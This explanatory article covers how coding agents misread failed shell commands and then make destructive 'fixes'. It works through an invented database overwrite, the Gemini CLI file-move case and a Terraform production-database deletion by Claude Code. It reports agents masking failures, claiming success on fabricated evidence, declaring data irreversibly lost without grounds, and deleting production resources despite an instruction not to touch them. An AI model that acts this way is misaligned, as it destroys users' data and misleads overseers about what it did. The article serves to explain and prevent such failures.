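# Cascading destructive fixes when coding agents misread a failed command

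## How a coding agent learns whether a command worked

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands and file edits, reading the results and choosing its next step. Widely used examples include Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). These agents work in the same terminal as the developer and can do most of what the developer can, including compiling a program, running its tests, deleting a folder or emptying a database. In several sessions since 2025, an agent ran a command, misjudged the result, and then destroyed data while trying to fix the problem. A well-known case is the Gemini CLI incident of July 2025, in which files went to a folder that the agent could not find. In some cases, the first mistake left the data intact and the attempted repair destroyed it. How that can happen depends largely on what an agent can see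 of its own commands.

### One command, there and back

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, runs the commands and returns their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the current directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a shell command or edit a file. The harness executes the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message and no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

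Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, gives a small example. A user asks for a list of the Python files in the current directory. The model returns a structured block that names the tool, `bash`, and the command, `ls *.py`. The developer's program passes that command to Bash, the usual Linux shell (command interpreter). Bash expands the pattern into the matching file names and starts `ls`, which prints `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`. The program puts those two lines in a result block with the same identifier as the request and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model now has the two file names in its prompt and can write its answer.

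That text is all the model gets. A developer at the keyboard can open the folder in another window and look. The model can find out about the disk only through a further tool call, and if it makes none, its next step rests on whatever came back from the last one. A misread result, in what follows, means a gap between what a command did and what the agent takes it to have done, or why. (Quotation marks and backslashes can also change between harness and shell, so that the command that runs is not quite the one the model wrote.)

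### Exit status, standard output and standard error

When a command ends, it leaves an exit status and up to two streams of text. The exit status is a number from 0 to 255, according to *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of GNU's Bash manual. Zero means success and any other value means failure. Bash returns 127 for a command it cannot find, 126 for a file it finds but cannot execute, and 128 plus the signal's number if a signal killed the process. It stores the latest status in the variable `$?` but does not print it, so an agent that needs the status has to read the variable or use a harness that does.

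A command writes its result to standard output and diagnostics to standard error. *Quine* (2026), a proposal to run language-model agents as ordinary Unix processes, lists progress indicators and warnings under standard error along with error messages, so text on that stream does not necessarily mean that the command failed. An empty screen does not show whether a command worked either, because commands such as `cp`, `mv` and `cd` normally print nothing when they succeed, and a failed command also shows nothing if its error text was sent elsewhere.

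Even the rule that zero means success has exceptions. GNU's *Exit status*, which covers the basic file and text utilities, lists fourteen programs that return other values or, in a few cases, give 0 and 1 different meanings. `grep`, a search program that the page doesn't cover, returns 1 when it finds no match, even though that may be the result the user wanted.

The harness determines how much of this reaches the model. According to Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, as of August 2026, Gemini CLI returns the command, the directory it ran in, both streams, the exit code and the numbers of any background processes. The page's advice is to check the error and exit-code fields to see whether a command succeeded. The sample code in Anthropic's guide merges the two streams into one and never reads the exit status. The guide's instructions include setting an error flag on failed calls,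 but the sample doesn't detect ordinary failures, so the developer has to add that check. A model behind a harness built from the sample alone would have to infer failure from the wording of the output, and a command that failed without printing anything would look the same as one that worked.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Suppose that the harness does pass on the exit status. The way an agent writes its command can still make that number worthless.

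Build tools print a lot of output, and a common habit is to keep only the end of it with a command like `build | tail -5`, where `build` stands for any build command. The vertical bar feeds the output of `build` into `tail`, which prints the last five lines. According to GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines*, Bash then returns the status of the last command, which here is `tail`. Since `tail` only has to print what it receives, it returns zero, and the harness receives a success even if the build stopped at its first file. With the `pipefail` option on, the pipeline instead returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if all of them succeeded. The option is off by default.

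The error message may survive even when the exit status is lost. By default, a pipe carries only standard output, so anything `build` wrote to standard error bypasses `tail` and still reaches the harness. Agents often prevent this by adding `2>&1`, which sends both streams through `tail` and truncates the errors along with the other output, or `2>/dev/null`, which discards standard error.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports how often agents masked a failed command in its experiments. The agents' instruction files contained an outdated path, so the recommended command for `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests, found no tests and exited with an error. The agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`, so the shell returned success. In 19 of 40 such runs with Anthropic's Sonnet model, the agent's first check of its bug fix ran no tests. The smaller Haiku model discarded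 the error text with `2>/dev/null` in 16 of 38 runs. These results show that capable models masked a failure out of habit, when nothing in the task called for it. Because the fault was planted, the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, and the outdated paths did not affect whether the agents fixed the bug.

Agents also like to put several commands into one tool call, and here a single character matters. GNU's *3.2.4 Lists of Commands* gives the rules. Commands with a semicolon between them run one after another whatever happens, and the list returns the status of the last. With `&&` between them, the second command runs only if the first returned zero. Compare two ways of moving a folder by hand:

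- `cp -r data backup; rm -r data`
- `cp -r data backup && rm -r data`

If a command copies `data` and then deletes the original, the operator between the two steps determines what happens when the disk fills up during the copy. With a semicolon, the shell still deletes `data` and returns zero because the deletion succeeded. With `&&`, the shell stops after the failed copy and leaves `data` alone. A single `&` at the end of a command runs it in the background and returns zero immediately, before the command's result is known.

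Harnesses also cut long output, because a model can take in only so much text, and they cut it in different places. The sample function in Anthropic's guide keeps the first 100 lines and adds a note with the total, so it can miss errors from tools that print them last. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the first 10,000 and the last 10,000 characters once the output passes 30,000. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code treats results it counts as valid differently from failures. The model gets valid output whole up to about 30,000 characters. Beyond that, it gets a short preview from the start and the path of a file with the saved output. It gets failed output whole only up to about 10,000 characters, and beyond that an excerpt from the beginning and end, with no saved file. If a semicolon masked a failed build's status, so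 that the command returned zero, a long log ending in an error would count as valid and the model would get only a preview of its opening lines. The agent would have to open the saved file to see the error.

The last gap concerns place. A shell reads a relative path such as `data/` from its current directory, and `cd` changes that directory, but for how long depends on the harness:

| Harness | Effect of `cd` on the next tool call |
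|---|---|
| Sample code in Anthropic's Bash tool guide | The new directory stays, because one Bash process serves all calls |
| Claude Code, main session | The new directory stays if it lies inside the project or a folder the user has added; otherwise the harness goes back to the project folder and says so in the result |
| Claude Code, subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) | No effect |
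| Gemini CLI | No effect: the directory is a setting of each call |

The entry for Gemini CLI is an inference from Google's description that each command runs in its own `bash -c` process, or in PowerShell on Windows. If an agent runs `cd build` in one call and a deletion in the next, the deletion can act on different folders under different harnesses without either command reporting an error. Harnesses also treat variables differently. In Claude Code, a value set with `export` is gone by the next command, whereas the persistent session in Anthropic's sample keeps it.

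### Three ways to misread a result

An agent can mistake a failure for a success, mistake a success for a failure, or recognise a failure but attribute it to the wrong cause.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotates 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In one run, the agent had to enter a code repository before building a website in it. Its command was meant to find the hidden `.git` folder that marks a repository and use `cd` to move into the parent folder. The command printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote the whole site in the wrong directory. The first error message came 21 steps later, when `git add` found no repository. This is a silent failure, in which a command does not do what its author intended and reports no error. The search may have found nothing, in which case the helper program `dirname` would have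 returned a single dot, which stands for the current directory, and `cd` would have succeeded without changing directory.

An agent can also mistake a success for a failure. Claude Code accepts an exit status of 1 as a normal result from a short list of programs, including `grep` and `diff`. It counts a 1 from any other program as a failure, and Anthropic gives examples where that is wrong: `cmp` returns 1 when two files differ, and `pgrep`, which searches for running processes, returns 1 when it finds none. So if an agent uses `pgrep` to confirm that a server has stopped, the result counts as a failure exactly when the server has stopped. Warnings on standard error can also make a success look like a failure. An agent that misreads a success may try to repair something that was working.

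A timeout shows that a command did not finish in the time allowed. A copy or a database change may be mostly complete by then, so it would be wrong to treat the command as either a success or a failure.

An agent that notices a real failure but mistakes its cause goes on to work on the wrong problem. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to create the folder `/srv/shared`. It put `sudo`, the program that grants administrator rights, in front of its command, and the shell returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that the program was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, built the folder under its home directory and carefully checked the access rules there. Its second attempt had been `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, and the only error was again that the shell could not find `sudo`. The shell runs the command after `&&` only if the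 one before it returns zero, so `mkdir` must have succeeded, and the folder already existed when the agent announced that it could not create it.

Sometimes the result of a failed command doesn't include the cause. For example, Anthropic documents an optional limit on the memory that Claude Code's commands may use on Linux. If a command exceeds this limit, the operating system kills it, and the agent has to guess why because the result contains no mention of the limit.

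Agents also tend to stick with wrong diagnoses. In 24% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' sample, the agent spent most of its steps after the point of no recovery repairing the wrong problem. The models date from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and newer ones may do better. Any of these misreadings can give the agent a false premise, which is an unverified belief about the task or the environment that later actions depend on.

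### The destructive fix

A destructive fix is a repair or cleanup that overwrites or deletes data. It can be harmless, as when a developer deletes a damaged build folder and rebuilds its contents from the source files. It causes problems when the data exist nowhere else, or when the thing the agent is repairing was never broken.

In an invented example, a small shop keeps its orders in one database file, `shop.db`, and has no other copy. The owner asks an agent to add a column for discounts.

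| Command | What happens | What the agent concludes | The orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python migrate.py 2>/dev/null; echo finished` | The script needs a library that is not installed and stops before it opens the database. The error text is gone, the screen shows "finished", and the status is zero. | The column is in place. | Intact |
| `python check.py` | The check prints "no such column: discount". | The migration damaged the file. | Intact |
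| `cp template.db shop.db` | `cp` replaces the database with an empty one that the project keeps for its tests. The template already has the new column. | The database is repaired. | Lost |
| `python check.py` | The check finds the column and prints "OK". | The task is done. | Lost |

The failed migration did the shop no harm. Running `migrate.py` again with its error text visible would have shown which library was missing, and the job would have been done a minute later. This was still true after the first run of `check.py`, which correctly reported that the column did not exist. The agent came up with the idea that the file was damaged because it thought the migration had succeeded and needed another explanation for the missing column. If the file had been damaged, replacing it would have been fairly sensible.

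Two ordinary features of the tools also contributed to the failure. `cp` overwrites an existing file without asking, unless the user has configured it otherwise, and prints nothing afterwards. `check.py` only tests for a column, so an empty table passes. The agent checked its work both before and after the loss, but it never tested its explanation of the first bad result. It could have done so without changing anything by counting the orders in the file.

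An exit status would not have helped much here, because `echo` had replaced the failing status with a zero. If the command had used `&&` instead of the semicolon, `echo` would not have printed "finished" and the harness would have received a non-zero status. The agent still could not have told why the command failed, because it had discarded the output that explained the failure.

### What an agent's account of its own error is worth

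After a loss, users tend to ask the agent what happened and why. The answers can be fluent and sound contrite, and readers easily take them for confessions. In the loop that Bolin describes, the harness appends the user's question to the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply from that prompt by the same process that produced the commands. The question's wording is part of the prompt, so an accusing question may well shape the answer.

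When a model explains what it did, the earlier commands and their outputs are normally still in the prompt. Codex also sends back the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, so the explanation can draw on more than the user sees. When the agent lists the commands it ran, with their order and output, it is reporting the log, which is useful to someone facing several hundred tool calls. The user can check that list in Claude Code, which writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The file matters most in long sessions. When the conversation outgrows the model's limit, the harness replaces it with a summary that may omit early details, and an agent that later explains an early step may be working from that summary.

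Even a complete log is weak evidence of why a command failed, because it records the command the model wrote and the result that came back, but not what the shell received. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded sessions from real development work and found that judgments made from the transcripts blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures, although the path between model and program had caused more than half of them. Outside observers made those judgments, not agents explaining their own failures, so the figure applies to agents only by analogy. But an agent looking back has the same transcript with the same gap, so it may well apologise for writing a faulty command when the command it wrote was correct.

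Agents also wrongly claim success. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the agent at some point used fabricated evidence to claim results or completion, mostly after the run could no longer recover.

Claims about motive are weaker still. Suppose the shop owner asks why the orders are gone and the agent replies, "I assumed the file was corrupt because the check had failed, and I was careless not to make a copy." The log can show that the check failed before `cp` ran and that no command made a copy. It can also show the agent's assumption if the agent wrote it down before acting, and such a note is better evidence than anything the agent writes afterwards. Nothing in the log can confirm that the agent was careless.

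## Gemini CLI, July 2025: files moved to a folder the agent could not find

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out coding agents, asked Gemini CLI to move the contents of one folder into another. The agent ran a few ordinary commands, could not find the files afterwards and declared them permanently lost. Gupta then published an explanation that each file had overwritten the one before it, and news sites and incident databases repeated it. He later found the files in the root folder of his C: drive.

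The agent probably destroyed no files in this case, although the case is well known as an example of file destruction after a misread command. It is still relevant here because the agent did lose track of the files, and slightly different commands can cause the loss Gupta described.

### The session

Gupta was a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware, according to a Mashable report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He described himself as a curious product manager, not a developer. He was trying Gemini CLI as an alternative to Claude Code and kept his experiments in a test folder named `claude-code-experiments`. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, dates the incident to 21 July.

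He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move all the existing files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". His wording appears in a long discussion of the case on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The site frontpage has a copy of that discussion.

The rename failed, and the agent reported that it could not rename the directory it was in. This is normal because Windows does not allow a folder to be renamed while it is a running program's current directory. The agent read this failure correctly and said it would try a different approach. One commenter, nojs, wrote that this phrase always made them nervous with Claude too, since it usually comes when something critical has made the task impossible and the agent should stop and say so.

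According to the Indian news site LatestLY, the agent said that it would first create a new folder and then move the files into it. Its command was:

`mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The two dots stand for the parent of the current folder, which here was the desktop. The new folder should therefore have appeared on the desktop, next to the old one. Gupta's request didn't say where the folder should go, so the location was the agent's choice. The agent took the command to have worked and went on to the move:

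`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

Afterwards the agent unexpectedly found subfolders still in the project folder. The commenter clippyplz explained that on Windows, the asterisk in a `move` command matches only the files at the top level and leaves the folders behind. Despite the unexpected result, the agent moved the subfolders separately without finding out where the first batch had gone.

The agent reported success, but Gupta saw no new folder on his desktop. When he asked about it, the agent searched and found nothing. Part of the difficulty was that the agent's tools for listing, reading and searching files work only inside a root directory, according to an older copy of the Gemini CLI documentation. The root is usually the folder where the user started the program. The agent repeatedly told Gupta that it could see and interact only with what was inside the project directory. The shell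 itself has no such limit, so the agent could write to places where its listing tool could not look, and it had just used the shell to move everything out of the project directory.

The agent also tried to reverse the moves. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178*, the Japanese edition of the same record, says the attempt failed. By then the project folder was empty. The agent wrote that `mkdir` had probably failed silently, that it had misread the later moves as successful, and that those moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It added that it had lost the data and that the failure was irreversible.

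### Which shell ran the commands

The same command can do different things in different Windows shells, so any explanation has to start with which shell the harness used. Gupta attached a transcript to issue 4586, his report in Gemini CLI's public bug tracker, and the AI Incident Database calls that transcript the "full powershell conversation". PowerShell is the newer of the two standard Windows shells, and the older is `cmd.exe`, often called the Command Prompt.

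The label most likely describes the window in which Gupta started Gemini CLI, rather than the shell that ran the agent's commands. According to the older Gemini CLI documentation, the shell tool on Windows ran each command with `cmd.exe /c`, which starts a new Command Prompt, executes the command and exits. Google has since changed this to `powershell.exe`, according to its documentation as of August 2026. The agent's `mkdir` and `move` commands exist in both shells, so they don't show which one it used. But the older documentation makes `cmd.exe` much more likely for July 2025, and most of the commenters who tried to reproduce the fault also assumed it.

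### Gupta's explanation

Gupta published his account on 25 July, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). He wrote that the agent's `mkdir` command had almost certainly failed, but the agent treated it as successful and began moving files to a folder that did not exist.

The second step depends on a real feature of `move`. The command puts a file inside the destination if that is an existing folder, but if nothing of that name exists, it treats the last part of the path as a new name for the file. According to Gupta, Windows expands the asterisk into a list of files and moves each in turn. The first file would be renamed `anuraag_xyz project`, and each later file would take the same name and replace the one before it, so only the last would survive. Slashdot and the AI Incident Database both repeated this explanation.

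Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line, that he had analysed the events and written the text with the help of AI, and that he wanted experts to say whether his explanation was accurate. The reports tended to leave out these caveats.

`mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails, and the commenter Ukv doubted that it could fail silently. Gupta had written that the number of different error codes might have confused the agent, but gwynforthewyn pointed out that a program calling `mkdir` doesn't need a list of codes because it only has to compare the exit status with zero. If the harness passed on the status and the error text, a failed `mkdir` should have been easy to notice.

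Gupta's text also gave the wrong location for the surviving file. It said the renamed file would end up in the original folder, but a path starting with two dots leads to the parent folder. The commenter crazygringo noticed the error after trying the command in a terminal.

### What `move` and `mv` do when the folder is missing

The more serious objection was about the wildcard. Gupta had cited Microsoft's page on the `move` command, but several commenters on frontpage who followed the link could not find the behaviour he described. Two others, layer8 and Ukv, said `move` does not work that way. When several files match and the destination does not exist, it stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file."

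Another commenter, llm_nerd, also disagreed with Gupta, but claimed that a wildcard move creates the missing folder and puts the files in it. This contradicts the first objection, which has better support because two people gave the same specific error message, while llm_nerd said only that the behaviour was easy to verify. Under either objection, no file overwrites another.

PowerShell's `Move-Item` command would have produced a third result. According to Microsoft's documentation, when a user pipes a set of text files to it and the destination folder is missing, it renames the first file to the folder's intended name, then reports that a file of that name already exists. The remaining files stay where they were. The command does not create the folder, even with the `Force` option. llm_nerd called PowerShell's version logical and free of these problems. That is too generous, because although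 no file is lost, one still ends up with the wrong name.

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the command is `mv`. QNX's *mv (host)* manual page describes a version that follows the POSIX standard and has two forms. The first takes a single source file and a target file, and the second takes one or more source files and a target directory that must already exist. A commenter tested the second form on Linux by moving three files to a missing folder, and `mv` stopped with "No such file or directory". Another commenter moved a single file to a missing folder, and `mv` renamed the file and returned zero.

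| Command | One file, nothing at the destination | Several files, nothing at the destination | A file already has the destination name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` in `cmd.exe` | Renames the file | Stops with an error, according to two commenters; creates the folder, according to one | Asks first at the keyboard, but not in a batch file |
| `Move-Item` in PowerShell | Renames the file | Renames the first, then reports an error | Reports an error and leaves the second file in place |
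| `mv` on Linux | Renames the file and returns zero | Stops with an error | Overwrites, usually without asking |

The last column matters for agents. Windows `move` prompts before replacing a file when someone types the command at the keyboard, as the commenter fireattack showed with a copy of the prompt. According to layer8, it does not prompt when run from a batch file (a saved script of commands) unless the script includes the option `/-Y`, presumably because the designers assumed nobody would be there to answer. An agent's command falls somewhere between the two cases, and layer8 left open which rule applied in Gupta's session. The option `-i` makes `mv` prompt, and QNX's version writes the prompt to standard error, but this is of little use if the harness cannot pass back an answer.

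All of these safeguards against several files sharing one name work only if the command receives the files together. Suppose that a folder holds five files, `a` to `e`, and an agent on Linux moves them one at a time to a folder that doesn't exist:

`for f in *; do mv "$f" ../backup; done`

The first `mv` renames `a` to `backup`. The second replaces that file with `b`. After the fifth, `backup` holds the contents of `e` and the other four files are gone. Each `mv` returns zero and prints nothing. Gupta described this loss, and it doesn't take anything unusual to cause it. The commenter HocusLocus suggested that an AI assistant might well expand a wildcard itself and issue a separate command for each file. An agent that then found a file where it expected a folder could delete it and run `mkdir` again, losing the fifth file as well.

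Adding a trailing slash to the destination prevents this. With `../backup/`, `mv` requires the destination to be a directory, so all five moves fail and the files stay in place. HocusLocus had made a habit of typing the slash for this reason. When fireattack tried a trailing backslash on Windows, `move` printed a message that it could not find the path and had moved no files. But fireattack also pointed out that nobody can be sure a language model will write the slash every time.

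GNU's `mv` has options that do the same job more visibly. With `-t`, the user names the target directory separately, and `mv` never treats it as a new file name. With `--no-clobber`, `mv` leaves existing files alone, so in the loop above `a` would get the wrong name and the other four files would stay where they were. Plain `--backup` keeps a copy of the file being replaced, but each new copy can replace the previous one. Five moves in a row would then leave only the last two files, while `--backup=numbered` would keep all five.

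The design of the commands is partly to blame. crazygringo argued that moving and renaming should be separate commands, and that neither should overwrite anything without an explicit instruction. Otherwise, what a command does depends on what is on the disk when it runs. Windows has had a separate rename command, `ren`, since the first version of DOS, as int_19h pointed out, but Microsoft let `move` rename too. This ambiguity rarely causes trouble for a person who can see the folder, but an agent that assumes an earlier `mkdir` worked can lose four files out of five.

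### Five files under each explanation

The explanations make different predictions about what a listing would show after `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. Take a project folder with five files and some subfolders:

| Explanation | What happens to the five files | Files left in the project folder | New on the desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder is missing and each file overwrites the last | Four are lost and one has a new name | None | One file named `anuraag_xyz project` |
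| The folder is missing and `move` stops | None moves | All five | Nothing |
| The folder is missing and `move` creates it | All five move | None | A folder with five files |
| The folder is missing and PowerShell runs the command | One has a new name and four stay | Four | One file named `anuraag_xyz project` |
| `mkdir` created the folder in some other place | All five move | None | Nothing |

The commenters who went through the transcript reported that only subfolders remained in the project folder after the wildcard move, so the files had left it. One of them, clippyplz, saw neither a file nor a folder named `anuraag_xyz project` in the output for the desktop, and called this the smoking gun against Gupta's explanation. Only the last of the five rows fits both observations.

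The separate moves of the subfolders support the same conclusion. If the wildcard move had simply stopped, the next command would have moved a single folder to a destination that didn't exist. Windows would have renamed that folder to `anuraag_xyz project`, and it would have appeared on the desktop. If Gupta's explanation had been right, a file would already have had that name, so moving a folder onto it should have failed and left the subfolders in place. But the agent reported that the project folder was empty at the end.

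A deletion would also fit the listings, since it would leave nothing in the project folder or on the desktop, as in the last row. The commenter daxfohl at first suspected that the tool had detected a destination outside the project and deleted the files instead of moving them. In a later comment, daxfohl could not think of any way for a move to become a deletion, and guessed that the files still existed somewhere, perhaps in the root folder. Ukv similarly suggested that `mkdir` had succeeded, but that the two dots had led somewhere other than the desktop because the tool call had started from an unexpected folder.

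The agent's apology also drew an objection in *Another AI fail*, a discussion on the forum feddit.it, where the commenter immutable wrote that its explanation of what had happened to the files made no sense. The agent was right, however, that the moves had sent the files to a location it did not know. That is closer to what happened than anything in Gupta's longer analysis.

### The files in `C:\`

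The guess about the root folder was correct. The commenter suttontom quoted and linked to a later message by Gupta on issue 4586. Gupta wrote that he had found the files "in the C:\ root upon a deeper search" and apologised for raising the alarm. He blamed the agent's responses and the later analysis "by gemini and claude" for misleading him. He still considered it a valid user-experience bug, though not nearly as severe. From this, suttontom concluded that the deletion had never happened.

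The quotation is second-hand, but there is little reason to doubt it. Gupta had nothing to gain from the admission, and unlike his original explanation, it matches the listings. He did not say whether the files were loose at the top of the drive or in a folder there, and he did not explicitly say that all of them had survived.

The likeliest reason for the strange location is the quotation marks. The agent needed them because the folder's name contains a space. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a platform for JavaScript programs, and when Node.js passes a command that contains quotation marks to another Windows program, it normally puts a backslash in front of each. Many programs understand this convention. `cmd.exe` does not, and takes the backslash as part of the path. The command would then have arrived as:

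`mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`

On Windows, a path that starts with a backslash begins at the top of the current drive. The top has no parent folder, so the two dots have no effect, and `mkdir` creates `C:\anuraag_xyz project`, as it would have without them. The command succeeds, so it returns zero and prints nothing. The wildcard move uses the same quoted destination. Because that folder now exists, the command moves all the files into it.

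This is an inference, and Gupta's message doesn't mention quotation marks. But similar faults have occurred with other agents. According to a reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, certain quoting between PowerShell and `cmd.exe` can reduce a path to just the root of the drive. The command in that case was meant to delete folders, not move them, so the same kind of error did far more damage.

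If the inference is right, the agent's commands were reasonable, and a user who reviewed each one before it ran would have found nothing wrong. The agent's first avoidable mistake came later, when it assumed that files it could not see no longer existed. It had searched the places it could reach, and should have reported only that the files were not there. Instead it called the loss irreversible, and Gupta still believed this when he published his account four days after the date in the database.

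He had also asked another company's model for a second opinion, but the transcript could not show where the files were. Searching the whole drive for one of the missing file names would have been a better use of the time.

### Google's silence and the uncorrected record

Gupta confirmed to Mashable that he had written the report, and Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), a repost of the Mashable article.

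OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, mentions urgent patches by Google, but these more plausibly concern a separate security flaw than Gupta's case. The entry is an AI-generated summary that combines the case with that flaw, which could let an attacker run commands and copy data out unnoticed. It is unknown whether Gupta's report had any part in the later switch from `cmd.exe` to PowerShell.

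The correction has spread much less widely than the original story. The OECD entry describes the data loss as irreversible. The AI Incident Database says the moves overwrote all but one of the files, and a 2026 copy of its Japanese edition still has no correction. Anyone who uses these databases to count destructive incidents will include one in which, as far as anyone can tell, the user got his files back. These entries trace back to the agent's statement about its own failure, which the user repeated in his report. The press covered the report, and the databases relied on the press.

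### The check that Gupta found missing

Gupta also diagnosed the agent's behaviour, and that diagnosis has held up better than his explanation of the loss. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that he thought one cause of the failure was that the agent had no step for verifying its own work. He meant a read-after-write check, a separate read of the real state after a change and before anything that depends on it. The agent should have checked that the folder existed after running `mkdir` and before moving any files.

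Under his own explanation, the benefit is obvious. The check finds no folder, the agent stops, and all five files in the worked example stay where they are. Joining the two commands with `&&` would have had the same effect, as long as the failed `mkdir` returned a non-zero status. (`cmd.exe` accepts `&&`. The older version of PowerShell that Windows still includes does not.)

What actually happened is a harder test. If `mkdir` created a folder in the wrong place, it succeeded as far as its exit status was concerned, and `&&` would have let the move go ahead. Whether a read would have caught the error depends on how the agent made it. The most natural check repeats the path from the command:

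`dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

If the account above is right, this line would have gone through the same conversion as `mkdir`. `dir` would have found the new folder at the top of the C: drive and listed it as empty. The agent would have taken this as confirmation and moved the files as before. The built-in listing tool would not have settled the question either, because the desktop was outside its root directory.

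The plain command `dir ..` would have worked because it contains no quotation marks for the harness to alter. It would have listed the desktop without the new folder, showing that something was wrong while all of Gupta's files were still in the project folder. The cause would still have been unclear, and the agent might well have run `mkdir` again with the same result. That second failure would have been harmless, leaving at worst an empty folder at the top of the drive.

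## Terraform, 2026: a missing state file and the cleanup that followed

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the production database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, along with the network and servers around it. The agent did this with one command while cleaning up after an earlier mistake. Unlike Gupta's files, which had only gone missing, this data was deleted from its owner's account. Grigorev got it back because Amazon's cloud division, AWS, still held a copy that he could not see.

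He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, a post-mortem on his newsletter alexeyondata, and later in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Where the two accounts differ in a few details, the post-mortem is probably more accurate because it came first, in early March.

### What Terraform knows about a cloud account

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases. The user describes the resources they want in a configuration, and Terraform works out what to change. To do this, it needs a state file, which records the real resource that each configuration entry refers to. In an example from *Purpose of Terraform State*, the entry `foo` refers to the server with the ID `i-abcd1234`.

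According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, `terraform apply` creates whatever is in the configuration but not in the state, and destroys whatever is in the state but no longer in the configuration. It first checks the current condition of the resources in the state file with the cloud provider, but doesn't search the account for others. If a running database is missing from the state file, Terraform therefore treats it as one it still has to create.

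By default, Terraform keeps its state in a file called `terraform.tfstate` in the folder where the user runs it. HashiCorp's *State* warns that a file stored locally can be lost and recommends remote storage. If someone moves to a new computer with the configuration but without this file, Terraform has no record that the infrastructure described in the configuration already exists.

### A hundred resources instead of five or six

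Grigorev was moving the website of a second community, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent recommended a separate Terraform setup for it. He added the site to the existing setup instead so that both projects could share a private network, which he thought would save $5 to $10 a month. The new site therefore shared a configuration and a state file with the course platform, and that state file already tracked the platform's development and production databases.

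Grigorev had recently changed laptops. He assumed the state file was in S3, Amazon's file storage, but it was on the old computer. At about 10 pm he let the agent run `terraform plan`, which lists the intended changes, and then `terraform apply`. The plan contained about a hundred new resources, but he had expected five or six.

The plan was correct for an empty state, and the number of resources to be created was the clearest warning of the night. But Grigorev was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so `apply` started while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped the agent and asked why it was creating so much. It replied, correctly, that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

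At this point he had lost nothing. The platform was running, its database and nightly snapshots were intact, and the correct state file was still on the old computer. Trying to create a cloud resource that already exists generally produces a duplicate or a name-in-use error, rather than overwriting the original as `cp` can do with a file. The interrupted `apply` had left some duplicates, which would cost money until somebody removed them.

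### The archive arrives during the cleanup

Grigorev told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and to delete only those. In the interview, he said he had also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, and he had no reason to doubt it.

Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the new computer. He thought the cleanup was finished, so he pointed the agent to the archive to compare the new resources with the old ones, but the agent was still deleting.

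The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, where the production state file overwrote the one that the interrupted `apply` had written. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent only needed to read both files to compare them, so it could have unpacked the archive into any other folder. The overwritten file was Terraform's record of the duplicates and the most useful thing the agent had for the job.

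Terraform's command for replacing a state file includes a safety check that unpacking an archive bypasses. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, the command fails if the two files have a different "lineage", a value that identifies states with a common history. A state that began from nothing on the new laptop should have had a different lineage from the one on the old computer, so the command would probably have failed here.

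Even now the platform was running and every snapshot was in place. Moving one file out of the folder would have undone the mistake.

### The same command with a different state file

Then the agent reached something it could not delete with the AWS tool. It wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It reasoned that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler.

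This reasoning has some merit, because cloud resources depend on each other. In HashiCorp's example, servers have to be deleted before the subnets (sections of a network) they belong to. Terraform records such dependencies in the state file and deletes resources in the right order, while an agent deleting them by hand has to work out the order itself. Grigorev doesn't say what had blocked the deletion, but a dependency is a likely cause. He found the proposal logical and let it go ahead.

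HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes the command as removing every object that a configuration manages. A tutorial by HashiCorp is more exact: the command terminates everything specified in the state and leaves alone whatever the project does not manage. The effect of the same two words, typed in the same folder, therefore changed during the evening:

| State file in the folder | What `terraform apply` would create | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
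|---|---|---|
| None, as on the new laptop at 10 pm | About a hundred resources | Nothing |
| The file from the interrupted `apply` | The rest of the hundred | The duplicates |
| The file from the old computer | The five or six resources for the new site | The course platform and its database |

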